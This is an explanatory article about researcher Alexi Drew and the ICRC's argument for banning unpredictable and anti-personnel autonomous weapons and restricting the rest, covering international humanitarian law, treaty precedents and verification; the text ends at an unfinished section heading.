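# Alexi Drew and the Red Cross case for limits on autonomous weapons

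## Who is Alexi Drew, and what are autonomous weapons?

Alexi Drew is a researcher on technology and conflict who has worked as a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of war. Since May 2021 the ICRC has asked states to agree new binding rules on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. On its *Autonomous weapons* page, the ICRC asks states to prohibit AWS that are unpredictable or that target people, and to place strict restrictions on all others. Armed forces already use some AWS, mainly against missiles, radars and warships, and governments have argued about them at the United Nations for more than a decade.

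### Drew's career

Drew came to the subject through politics and cyber security. Drew's profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, lists a first degree in politics, philosophy and economics from the University of East Anglia, then a master's in transnational security studies and a 2018 doctorate in international relations, both from Royal Holloway, University of London. The thesis examined how states and non-state actors construct norms on cyber capabilities, meaning shared expectations about what governments may acquire and do in computer networks. Drew then worked as a research associate at the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London and lectured at Charles University in Prague. The profile already lists lethal autonomous weapons among Drew's research interests, along with disinformation and the growing role of industry in setting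 international norms. That listing doesn't show what position Drew took on the weapons, and the best-documented research from the King's years concerns Twitter.

The ICRC job is harder to date. *Alexi Drew*, an undated profile on the website of Elrha, a British charity that funds humanitarian research, says that Drew has been a technology policy adviser there "for over a year". It describes the work as advice on international norms and regulation for AI, cyber security and online platforms, and on the part these technologies play in preventing conflict. The profile also mentions Drew's place on the Cyber Technology External Advisory Group of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government created that department in February 2023, so Drew was at the ICRC at some point after then. The profile does not show which month Drew started or whether Drew still holds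 the post in December 2026.

### Escalation by tweet

*Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, 2020), a report for King's College London, examines whether a tweet can start a nuclear war. Heather Williams, the lead author, taught defence studies there at the time. The report happened to come out on the day in July 2020 when hackers took over the accounts of Joe Biden and Barack Obama, as Axios noted in *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war* (2020).

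The project behind it ran from September 2018 to April 2020, with $175,000 from the US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to King's College London's *Twitter Escalation* page, the team studied how leaders and officials used Twitter in international crises between 2018 and 2020. In May 2019 it held a one-day workshop with specialists from countries including Estonia, Russia, the United States and China. That month it also ran a simulation in which three groups of master's students, each with an expert facilitator, worked through a crisis involving social media. The team used the results to refine a second simulation, held a year later.

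The report's main conceptual claim is that escalation "now resembles a complex web more than a ladder". The ladder is an old image in nuclear strategy, which the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in *On Escalation* (1965). According to the magazine Prospect, the book described 44 rungs between a crisis and all-out nuclear war. On a ladder, two governments climb step by step, and each can in principle see where the other stands. A web has more paths and involves more people. Williams (2020), in *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse*, described several of these paths. A leader may write for voters at home and alarm a foreign government that reads the same message, or may post so much that nobody abroad can pick out the meaning. A hostile government may spread false stories to provoke a reaction. Independent hackers may leak documents or seize an official account,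 and push two states towards conflict.

During the US–Iran crisis of January 2020, Donald Trump tweeted more than 181 times in ten days, and 69 of those tweets were about Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, tweeted about the crisis 12 times. On 3 January the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, sent 23 tweets about meetings with allies and the American wish for a peaceful outcome. The next day Trump threatened to strike 52 sites in Iran, leaving readers in Tehran to guess which of the two men spoke for the United States.

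Those counts show that the channel was noisy and contradictory, but not that anyone in Tehran misread it, and the crisis ended without a war. Three groups of students are also thin evidence about how heads of government behave. The researchers' own conclusions were fairly modest. According to the National Defense University's *Spotlight Seminar* (2019) notice, a talk on the interim results described social media as less escalatory than the press and think tanks often suggest, because people mostly read a message through the beliefs they already hold. The final report kept some of that caution. It found that Twitter alone is unlikely to start a crisis, but that tweets can "enable or accelerate" one that is under way, as quoted in B&T's *Refrain From Tweeting During Crises*.

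It also judged Americans to be unusually exposed to disinformation on the platform. Williams gives the supporting figures: about 20 per cent of Americans used Twitter, compared with 6 per cent of Russians and 1 per cent of Indians. The advice to Washington was therefore that officials should agree before any crisis on how government accounts will be used, since there may be no time later. Once a crisis begins, leaders should stop tweeting and communicate only through coordinated official statements.

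### The ICRC and its advisers

The ICRC describes itself on its website as neutral, impartial and independent, and lists offices in over 90 countries. It takes no side in a war, which helps its staff to cross front lines and visit prisoners whom nobody else can see. It also promotes and helps to develop international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how parties may fight a war and protects the people caught up in it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has ratified, name the ICRC and give its delegates the right to visit prisoners of war. The Geneva Internet Platform's *International Committee of the Red Cross* page says that, on new technology, the organisation hosts expert and intergovernmental discussions and works to spread knowledge of the law.

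This history is a large part of why governments pay attention when the ICRC asks for new rules. Tucker (2021), in *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, wrote of its "unique standing among governments" and cited experts who expected its 2021 announcement to reshape the debate. In 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly asked states to agree on prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported their warning that the risks had "intensified" since the first appeal. Despite its standing, the ICRC has no vote, and only states can make a treaty.

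The ICRC settles its positions centrally, and its advisers then explain them. Peter Maurer, the president at the time, presented the 2021 position to diplomats in a speech published as *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. In an interview for Swissinfo's *'We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons'*, Georgia Hinds, another ICRC adviser, said that "we" see an urgent need for binding rules and that "we" have called for a treaty. Advisers who speak under the ICRC's name normally speak for the organisation in this way. A remark Drew makes about autonomous weapons in that role is therefore good evidence of the ICRC's view, but weaker evidence of any opinion specific to Drew. An ICRC paper without Drew's name on it is not evidence of what Drew wrote or argued.

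### How an autonomous weapon works

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "can autonomously select and engage targets without further human intervention". "Select" here refers to a mechanical process, not a deliberate choice.

One example of an autonomous weapon is a munition that searches for air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew loads a target profile, a stored description of the thing to strike, which in this case is the frequency and pulse pattern of a certain type of radar. The crew also sets the area the munition may search and how long it may stay in the air. Launching it may be the last human decision in the sequence. The munition then circles while its software compares each signal its sensors pick up with the profile. If the match is close enough, the munition dives at the source and explodes, without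 anyone having looked at that particular radar and decided to hit it. The crew knows what kind of object the weapon will strike and roughly where, but may not know which one or exactly when.

Other profiles work the same way. A heat shape can stand for a vehicle, and a certain speed and path can stand for an incoming missile. The software can be simple, since a sensor and a fixed rule are enough to meet the definition. Machine learning widens the range of things a profile can describe, because developers can train a system on thousands of images of tanks instead of writing down what a tank looks like. It also makes it harder to predict what the system will accept as a match.

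A weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches the screen with a hand on the stop button, because it strikes by default and the operator can only interrupt. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from March 2026, reports that militaries generally use today's systems in places with few or no civilians, and often under human supervision. It also says that limits on where these weapons operate and what they may attack are loosening, and that drone swarms and AI-assisted targeting add to the pressure on those limits.

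Remotely piloted drones are one of two technologies often confused with autonomous weapons. A drone's pilot may sit on another continent, but the pilot watches the video, picks out the target and releases the missile, so a person decides on each strike. A change of software can allow the same drone to find and hit a target by itself after losing its radio link. If it does so, it is an autonomous weapon for that strike.

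The other is software that recommends targets to a human commander. The ICRC calls these programs AI decision-support systems and treats them as a separate concern. They analyze large amounts of data to help officers decide, but a person still has to order the attack. The ICRC worries that their output can be unreliable and that people trust it too much. The difference between a recommendation and an autonomous strike is clear in principle but can become small in practice. An officer who approves a long list of suggested targets within minutes, with no time to check any of them, has formally made a decision but exercised little judgment. The distinction still determines which systems the ICRC's proposed treaty rules would cover, because the proposal concerns weapons that apply force by themselves.

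### Three rules of war

IHL already applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate, and the radar-hunting munition illustrates what each rule requires of the people who use the weapon.

Under the principle of distinction, an attacker must tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and must never direct an attack at civilians or their property. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A radar that guides missiles meets this test, but a radar at a civilian airport ordinarily does not, even if the two signals look similar to a munition's sensors. The test depends on an object's use as well as its type. The ICRC also applies it to technology companies,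 whose offices and servers are civilian objects on the face of it but can lose protection if an army relies on them for its operations.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this, so a commander has to weigh the value of destroying a radar that day against the risk to people in the building next door. The answer can change if a bus carrying passengers pulls up while the munition is still circling.

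The rule on precautions in attack applies before and during a strike. Those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. With the munition, the crew must do much of this before launch, when it chooses the profile, search area and flight time, unless it keeps a link through which it can call the weapon back. The ICRC stresses that people remain legally responsible throughout.

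### Where states negotiate

Most of the formal talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and others restrict landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2016 the CCW's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to study new technologies related to lethal autonomous weapons, and the group has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and the ICRC and campaign groups also attend. The GGE can draft and recommend, but it cannot adopt a treaty. That decision belongs to the member states, who hold a review conference roughly every five years, most recently in November 2026. Both the GGE and the member states work by consensus, so a single government can block a text that all the others accept, and some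 of the governments involved are developing these weapons.

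## What did the ICRC recommend in 2021, and why?

The ICRC first publicly voiced concern about AWS in 2011, and from 2015 it asked states for internationally agreed limits. For six years it left open whether these limits should be law, policy standards or shared good practice. On 12 May 2021 it decided in favour of law. In the paper released with Maurer's speech, the ICRC (2021) made three recommendations.

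In 2021, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapon systems (AWS), meaning those designed or used so that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended prohibiting anti-personnel AWS, which are "designed or used to apply force against persons". It said states should regulate all other AWS by combining limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use with requirements for human supervision.

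Diplomats call this combination of bans on some weapons and restrictions on the rest the "two-tier approach". In August 2026, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed that the organization was not seeking to ban all AWS and called the two categories it wanted prohibited "the most unacceptable", Al-Monitor reported. Human Rights Watch (2021) also wanted a ban on systems that target people. Its other proposed ban covered weapons that by their nature work without "meaningful human control", which can be interpreted in more ways than the ICRC's test of whether users can foresee the effects.

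Both of the ICRC's proposed bans cover weapons "designed or used" in a prohibited way, so they would apply even to uses the manufacturer never intended. A munition that behaves predictably over open desert may become unpredictable in a town full of similar-looking vehicles, and an army can load a profile of a human body into a weapon built to target tanks.

### Unpredictable weapons

Every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, so the scope of the ban depends on the word "sufficiently". Some of the unpredictability comes from the setting, because a longer flight, a larger area or a busier road brings more objects within range of the sensors. Some also comes from the design. In a simple radar-hunting munition, an engineer can read the rule that links a signal to a strike. A program trained by machine learning stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from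 them which feature of an image will produce a match. The ICRC calls this the "black-box" challenge. Testing helps mainly in conditions that resemble the tests, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

Systems that keep learning after launch are the clearest case. Their targeting parameters can change during an attack, so the version that strikes may differ from the one that engineers tested and lawyers approved. In its later position paper, the ICRC says that states must conduct a new legal review whenever learning software changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Nobody can do that while the weapon is in the air. The ICRC raises a similar concern in the paper about complex swarms, because the drones may behave together in ways that their designers can predict only as probabilities.

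The ICRC derives the ban from an existing rule. Customary IHL, which rests on the general practice of states, forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal or expected circumstances of use, its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon cannot direct it in any legal sense, and the ICRC compares launching one to "blind firing". They also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person or building, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account for a violation. A treaty ban would mostly spell out what the existing rule already implies, and would settle which autonomous weapons it covers.

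States generally agree that indiscriminate weapons are unlawful, so they will probably disagree mainly about how unpredictable a weapon must be to be banned. Many target-recognition programs learn from images during development and are frozen before use. A developer can measure how often such a program mistakes a tractor for a tank, and a commander might reasonably say that a known error rate makes the weapon predictable enough. The ICRC's texts leave room for this view, since the later paper requires users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Yet the same paper lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples of unpredictable AWS, and it doesn't limit this to weapons that keep learning during use. In an August 2026 advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) singled out "non-deterministic AI", which can respond differently to the same input. None of these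 texts sets an acceptable error rate, so the ban could remove anything from a few experimental designs to most camera-guided autonomous weapons, depending on how strictly it is read.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC gives both ethical and legal reasons for a ban on anti-personnel AWS. The ethical argument starts from people's moral agency, which machines lack. A soldier who deliberates about killing someone bears responsibility for the decision and has recognised the target as a human being. The soldier may also hold fire when the law would allow a shot. An AWS reduces the target to sensor data and leaves no point at which anyone could show restraint towards that individual, a result the ICRC calls "death by algorithm".

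The commander who launches the weapon does deliberate, but only about an area and a type of target, never about the particular person who dies. It is harder to say which weapons the argument should rule out. The ICRC acknowledges that people who share the concern often leave it unclear whether they would rule out all AWS, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly. It chose the narrowest of these options because it considers the concerns "most acute" there. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) adds an argument about fairness, drawn from its author's work in the Global South: the people who suffer most from these weapons will be those with the fewest means to develop their own or to defend themselves.

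The legal argument is that it is hard to recognise who is protected. IHL protects civilians unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. It also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or because wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A sensor would record the same movements whatever the motive, but a thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, while one who is helping the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts.

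Surrender is no easier to recognize, because the law prescribes no single way to do it. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. A badly wounded soldier may lie still, or may wave incoherently from pain. Any of these people can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, long after the user activated the weapon. The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It does not claim here that every such use would be illegal.

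Combatants, however, are lawful targets, and an army may kill them while they sleep or retreat. If a commander may shell a trench, why forbid a drone that attacks only the soldiers in it? The ICRC would answer that some of those soldiers may be wounded or surrendering by the time the drone arrives, and that the user can't know which of them it will select. The comparison with artillery weakens this answer, because a gunner ten kilometres away can't see who is wounded or surrendering either, and the law does not forbid shelling a defended trench for that reason. The drone differs because it selects individuals at close range and can go on doing so after resistance has ended. IHL also prohibits denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel AWS unable to recognise surrender or injury may break this rule, particularly in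 swarms. Its legal case is weakest for a short attack on soldiers who are still firing, in a place civilians left long ago, but the proposed ban would cover that attack too.

According to the ICRC, supporters of AWS also say that these weapons will be more precise than weapons a person controls, and better than humans at complying with the law. Soldiers do make mistakes out of fear, anger and exhaustion. The ICRC replies that people use both kinds of weapon, so the proper comparison is between people striking targets they have chosen and people releasing weapons at targets they have not chosen. This correction is useful because it separates precision from autonomy. The same camera and software could help a drone pilot identify a target and still leave the decision to the pilot.

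The ICRC also states that AWS make every existing difficulty of following the law worse. It offers no trials or error rates to support this claim, which could prove false for some future system. If software came to recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier does, the legal case for the ban would weaken and the ban would have to rest more on the ethical case. Armies also want autonomy for reasons other than accuracy, including speed, more weapons per operator, and the ability to continue an attack when the enemy jams the radio link.

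The ICRC also supports a complete ban on anti-personnel AWS because they could be misused outside war. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warns that police forces could adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire them too. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines is a precedent for treating people and objects differently, since it prohibits mines that a person sets off but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal.

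In 2021 the ICRC could also argue that a ban would require armies to give up little, because to its knowledge nobody was using anti-personnel AWS other than landmines. It later argued that a ban would work best before anyone developed them. That argument is now much weaker. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, and that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets near Bakhmut, and said of the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". A weapon used like that would kill the wounded along with everybody else, which is the outcome the ICRC feared. A ban would also now require some armed forces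 to give up a weapon they have tried and may value.

*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, repeated the proposal, calling a ban on anti-personnel AWS an urgent need. Its subtitle refers to the need to "revisit" a specific prohibition, which the GGE's draft report that summer had not included.

### Limits on everything else

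For autonomous weapons that are predictable and aimed at objects, the ICRC modelled its limits on what careful militaries already do. Warships use autonomous guns against incoming missiles, and some tanks carry systems that shoot down rockets. Most such weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, and many stay fixed in one place. In 2021, the ICRC used "such as" to present some of its limits as examples. By December 2025, it had dropped that phrase and said that new rules must impose these limits.

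The limit on targets would confine AWS to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC mentions a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel that temporarily houses troops. If the troops leave the hotel after the weapon is activated but before it strikes, the building becomes civilian again. A tank remains a military objective, and it is easier to tell from civilian objects. A target profile meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could also match the trucks of families fleeing the fighting.

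The ICRC recommended limits on duration, area and scale because, in its view, the user must assess, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it could make until it stops working would be lawful. Each extra hour, square kilometre or warhead adds possible strikes to assess, and a longer duration also gives circumstances more time to change. The ICRC gives no figures for these limits. The right figures would presumably differ between a ship's gun and a drone, but without them two states could accept the same rule and apply it very differently.

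The limit on situations would allow armies to use AWS only where civilians and civilian objects are not present, such as on the high seas away from shipping lanes or in a fenced military compound. It would rule out most towns, and is probably the most demanding restriction because so much modern fighting takes place in cities. It is also stricter than the rule of proportionality, which allows some attacks near civilians.

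Finally, a person should be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. This is hard to reconcile with one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is to keep a weapon working after it loses contact with its operator. The later version of the recommendations partly allows for this by requiring supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". Where supervision isn't feasible, the weapon must have an effective means of destroying or disabling itself.

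### One munition, three kinds of target

Loitering munitions that hunt radars, which the ICRC lists among the AWS already in service, show how the recommendations fit together. A munition with a fixed library of military radar signals should pass the predictability test, as long as its users understand how it will respond to decoys and false signals. It is not an anti-personnel weapon, even though the strike may kill the radar's operators, because it responds to radar signals rather than to people. A military radar is also a military objective by nature. The munition would therefore be lawful under the proposed treaty, provided there are limits on where and how long it flies and a way to call it off or make it destroy itself. Disputes are more likely over a radar beside an apartment block. A commander might judge that strike proportionate under existing law, but the ICRC would forbid using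 an AWS to carry it out.

If the army fits a camera and sets the munition to find armoured vehicles, the software could rule the munition out even though the targets are acceptable. Tanks and armoured personnel carriers are still military objectives by nature, and Maurer named tanks as an acceptable kind of target. But if the program keeps learning in flight, the munition falls under the ban on unpredictable AWS. If developers froze the program before launch, whether the munition is acceptable depends on the unsettled threshold and on the surroundings, as in Maurer's example of a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports. The ICRC says that launching an AWS against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes.

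Tanks have crews, so attacking one autonomously might amount to targeting people. The ICRC's 2021 wording, "apply force against persons", does not clearly settle this, but the treaty language it proposed in August 2026 does. That language would ban weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. A tank's profile represents a vehicle, so the crew's presence would not bring the munition under the ban. The ethical distinction is less clear, because an algorithm can kill a soldier inside the tank just as it can kill one standing next to it. A tank crew can also surrender, and software that matches the shape of a hull would not detect that.

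In the last step, the army loads a profile of the human body. This can be a small change. The ICRC noted in 2021 that sentry guns at some borders could already identify people on their own, and were not autonomous weapons only because a person had to authorise each shot. With the new profile, the munition falls under the ban on anti-personnel AWS, and supervising it or limiting its area or flight time would not make it acceptable. The August 2026 wording seems to cover indirect profiles too, such as the signal of a phone someone carries. If an operator has to confirm each target before the strike, the munition is no longer an AWS and the ban does not apply, even if the operator has only a few seconds to look.

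## Why ask for new binding rules when the law of war already applies?

Drew is not known to have argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons in any article, interview or testimony. The closest Drew came was in two remarks from autumn 2023, made after a discussion on AI in conflict at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London. The ICRC was a partner in the event, held in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit. In the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and humanitarianism at Chatham House event*, Drew called the evening useful because it brought together people with different views, and said it was vital that talks at the summit and afterwards "consider the plight of people in conflict zones". Drew began the second remark with "From the ICRC's point of view", and neither remark mentions autonomous weapons or new law.

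Other ICRC staff have made the public case. Georgia Hinds gave evidence at the first public session of the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems, according to the UK Parliament transcript, and Neil Davison explained the subject in a podcast for Red Cross Red Crescent Magazine (2023). The argument for a treaty is therefore the ICRC's, and it is not known whether Drew has different reasons for supporting it.

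### What the law already forbids

Weapons that find their own targets are older than the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, cites the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on German submarines from 1943. International humanitarian law applies to such weapons as it does to any others. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reaffirmed this in 2019, and the UN General Assembly did the same in 2023 and 2024. The dispute is over what the law requires of people who use autonomous weapons.

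The ICRC gave its fullest answer in its position paper, first published in October 2025 and later reissued with an executive summary. Some of that answer is uncontroversial, such as the point that an autonomous weapon that spreads a chemical agent or causes superfluous injury is as illegal as one with a human operator.

The paper then takes a stricter view of how the law applies to each use. Whenever an AWS selects and strikes something, it counts the strike as an attack that began when a person activated the weapon. Its reasoning is that only people can make legal judgments, and activation is their last chance to do so. The ICRC therefore expects users to assess every possible strike in advance. The CCW's 1996 landmine rules offer some support for dating the attack from activation, since several duties that normally go with an attack apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

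The ICRC also holds that a built-in safety feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If an AWS works too fast for anyone to intervene, and another available weapon would allow time to call off the strike or warn civilians, the law may, in the ICRC's view, require the commander to use the other weapon.

### Why the ICRC wants a treaty as well

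If every state accepted this reading, a treaty would add little for many AWS. Not all of them do, and even the meaning of "attack" is disputed. Suppose an army releases a swarm to hunt armoured vehicles for three hours. If each strike is a separate attack, each has to be proportionate by itself. But if the whole operation is one attack, a commander could weigh all the vehicles destroyed against all the civilians killed, and a strike that would be disproportionate by itself might be allowed.

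A group of states that includes Britain, France and Germany says lawyers must assess military advantage from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a single, finite aim, such as destroying the radars of one air-defence system, but not for unrelated strikes by the same weapon. Its proposed limits on area, duration and the number of strikes would make this disagreement matter less.

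In April 2023, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said that the organisation does not ask for new binding rules "often, or lightly", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. It asked for them on autonomous weapons because states draw different limits from the same existing law.

The ICRC also fears that the most permissive reading of the law will become accepted by default. State practice can become customary law if states accept it as law, and it also influences how lawyers interpret treaties. If several armies use AWS in towns and few governments object, it becomes harder to argue that the law forbids it. The position paper warns that such patterns "may become difficult to reverse".

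There is some evidence of drift in human control over weapons. Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions* summarises a study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts of loitering munitions developed since the 1980s. With most of these weapons, a person still authorises each strike but the system designates the target, and Bode and Watts find the effect on human control worrying. They studied military practice and social norms, so their work does not show that the law has changed. Asking for a treaty is also risky, because if states negotiate over a limit and then refuse it, a government can later cite the refusal as proof that the limit was never law.

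A treaty would also help the people who build and use the weapons. A manufacturer has to decide years ahead whether a drone needs a recall link, a self-destruct mechanism or a restricted library of targets, and it may sell to governments whose lawyers read the law differently. Hinds told Swissinfo in 2024 that armies, industry and developers all need binding guidance. How much certainty a treaty would give them depends on its wording. A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" predict would leave a drone company about as unsure of what it may build as it is now.

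The last part of the case does not depend on what existing law says. The position paper expressly leaves out ethics, accountability, police use and the spread of AWS to armed groups, all of which the ICRC counts as reasons for new rules. The ICRC also argues that states have used treaties to ban or restrict weapons that the general rules would sometimes permit, because they judged the harm to people too great for the military gain. This precedent matters most for anti-personnel AWS, since a complete ban would go beyond what the ICRC says existing law forbids.

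An August 2026 essay on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog makes the ethical case more sharply than the institution's legal papers do. Its author writes that when an AWS kills a person, no one "holds that death in conscience and chooses it", and objects that talk of thresholds and acceptable risk hides the decision. Better software will not persuade a reader who accepts this. Such convictions have limited legal support in the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), the vast majority of people polled reject letting machines take life-and-death decisions. But answers to such a general question give a treaty drafter little guidance on, say, a gun that shoots down missiles.

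### The blinding-laser precedent

In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them on the battlefield. The ICRC's position paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) treats this ban as a model for AWS and sets it beside the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced certain exploding bullets. Both agreements prevented injuries instead of responding to them. Neither banned related technology, and armies still use lasers against equipment.

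The laser ban shows that the CCW can ban a weapon early and by consensus. China, Russia and the United States all joined the protocol. It is less clear that AWS are similar. The laser ban covers one kind of device with one purpose, and armies gave up nothing they relied on. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and several militaries already depend on it. The ICRC says the laser ban succeeded because nobody had fielded the weapons, so everyone could comply. In its 2026 paper, it says that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". States banned lasers in 1995 before anyone had fielded them, but the reported killings in Ukraine mean it is at least partly too late to do the same for AWS that target people.

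Campaigners have long argued for early action. Human Rights Watch (2016) pressed for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons ahead of the CCW's review conference that December. Ten years later, a ban would be pre-emptive for only some of the weapons the ICRC wants to prohibit.

Landmines may be the closer comparison, since the ICRC describes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A person or vehicle sets them off, and nobody decides on each explosion. States first regulated sea mines in 1907, requiring some to become harmless once the user lost control of them. They restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and, when most governments found even those inadequate, banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in victims. But it came after the damage had been done, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland,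 which all border Russia, decided to leave it.

### Are existing law and weapons reviews enough?

Russia has argued at the UN that the existing law of war is sufficient, and Britain and the United States have at times taken milder versions of this view. Their case rests partly on national weapons reviews. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers examine the design, test results and expected uses, and can reject the weapon or attach conditions. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

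The ICRC concedes that a rigorous legal review of a weapon should "already lead to the imposition of many of these limits". But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon and apply that government's reading of the law, so two careful reviews of the same drone can reach opposite results. Reviewers also need to know how the weapon will behave, which is hard to establish for software that changes with use. And because a review tests legality, a lawful weapon would pass even if most people found it abhorrent.

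This answers the claim that reviews make a treaty unnecessary. Reviews would still be just as important under a treaty, because the same national lawyers would have to apply it. If the text leaves "sufficiently" undefined, they will disagree about the new rule as they do about the old ones.

### Would voluntary rules work faster?

Governments can agree a declaration in months, revise it when the technology changes and include technical detail that would be out of place in a treaty. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, have taken this approach. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* argues more broadly that technology is outpacing diplomacy and that keeping human control will mean accepting imperfect solutions.

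The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said before the 2026 REAIM summit that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected were not enough. Recent American policy gives some support to this argument. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law at the University of Edinburgh, told Fleming in October 2025 that the United States used to have a relatively cautious framework for autonomous weapons. In his view, the current administration rejects what it considers unnecessary constraints on developing lethal capabilities. A new government can drop a policy that its predecessor adopted voluntarily. Leaving a treaty usually requires notice and a public explanation, although governments that felt threatened have still left the landmine treaty.

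States can adopt voluntary rules and still negotiate a treaty. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the debate as stuck on whether to have a treaty, which he considers the wrong way to frame it. States could share methods for testing target-recognition software now, and a later treaty could refer to them. The ICRC's objection applies much less to declarations that prepare for binding law than to those that replace it.

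### Can anyone check the software?

Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but neither can easily tell whether a drone will wait for an operator's approval, because the same aircraft can operate with or without it and an update can change this overnight. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a paper on the website of Stanford University's Freeman Spogli Institute, compares the talks on these weapons to the nuclear negotiations of the Cold War, but the comparison is weakest on verification. Bhuta raises the related problem that technical change could quickly make a ban ineffective even if states accepted it.

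The ICRC's position paper proposes no inspection scheme, and the laser protocol has none either. In this respect the proposal resembles the rest of IHL, which forbids killing prisoners but does not send inspectors to watch every soldier. Compliance with such rules depends on training, military discipline, prosecutions and the fear of exposure.

Investigators could also check compliance with some of the proposed limits after an attack. They can establish what a weapon hit, how far it was from civilians and how long it flew, and they can examine wreckage for a self-destruct mechanism. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions shows that drafters can write checkable limits for weapons with sensors. It exempts munitions that contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, provided that each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic devices to destroy and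 deactivate itself. An inspector with a captured example could check most of these conditions. The ICRC's own recommendations contain no comparable numbers. The hardest question to settle would be whether a person or the software chose a given target, because the answer would often depend on logs that only the attacker holds.

### What if the major powers stay out?

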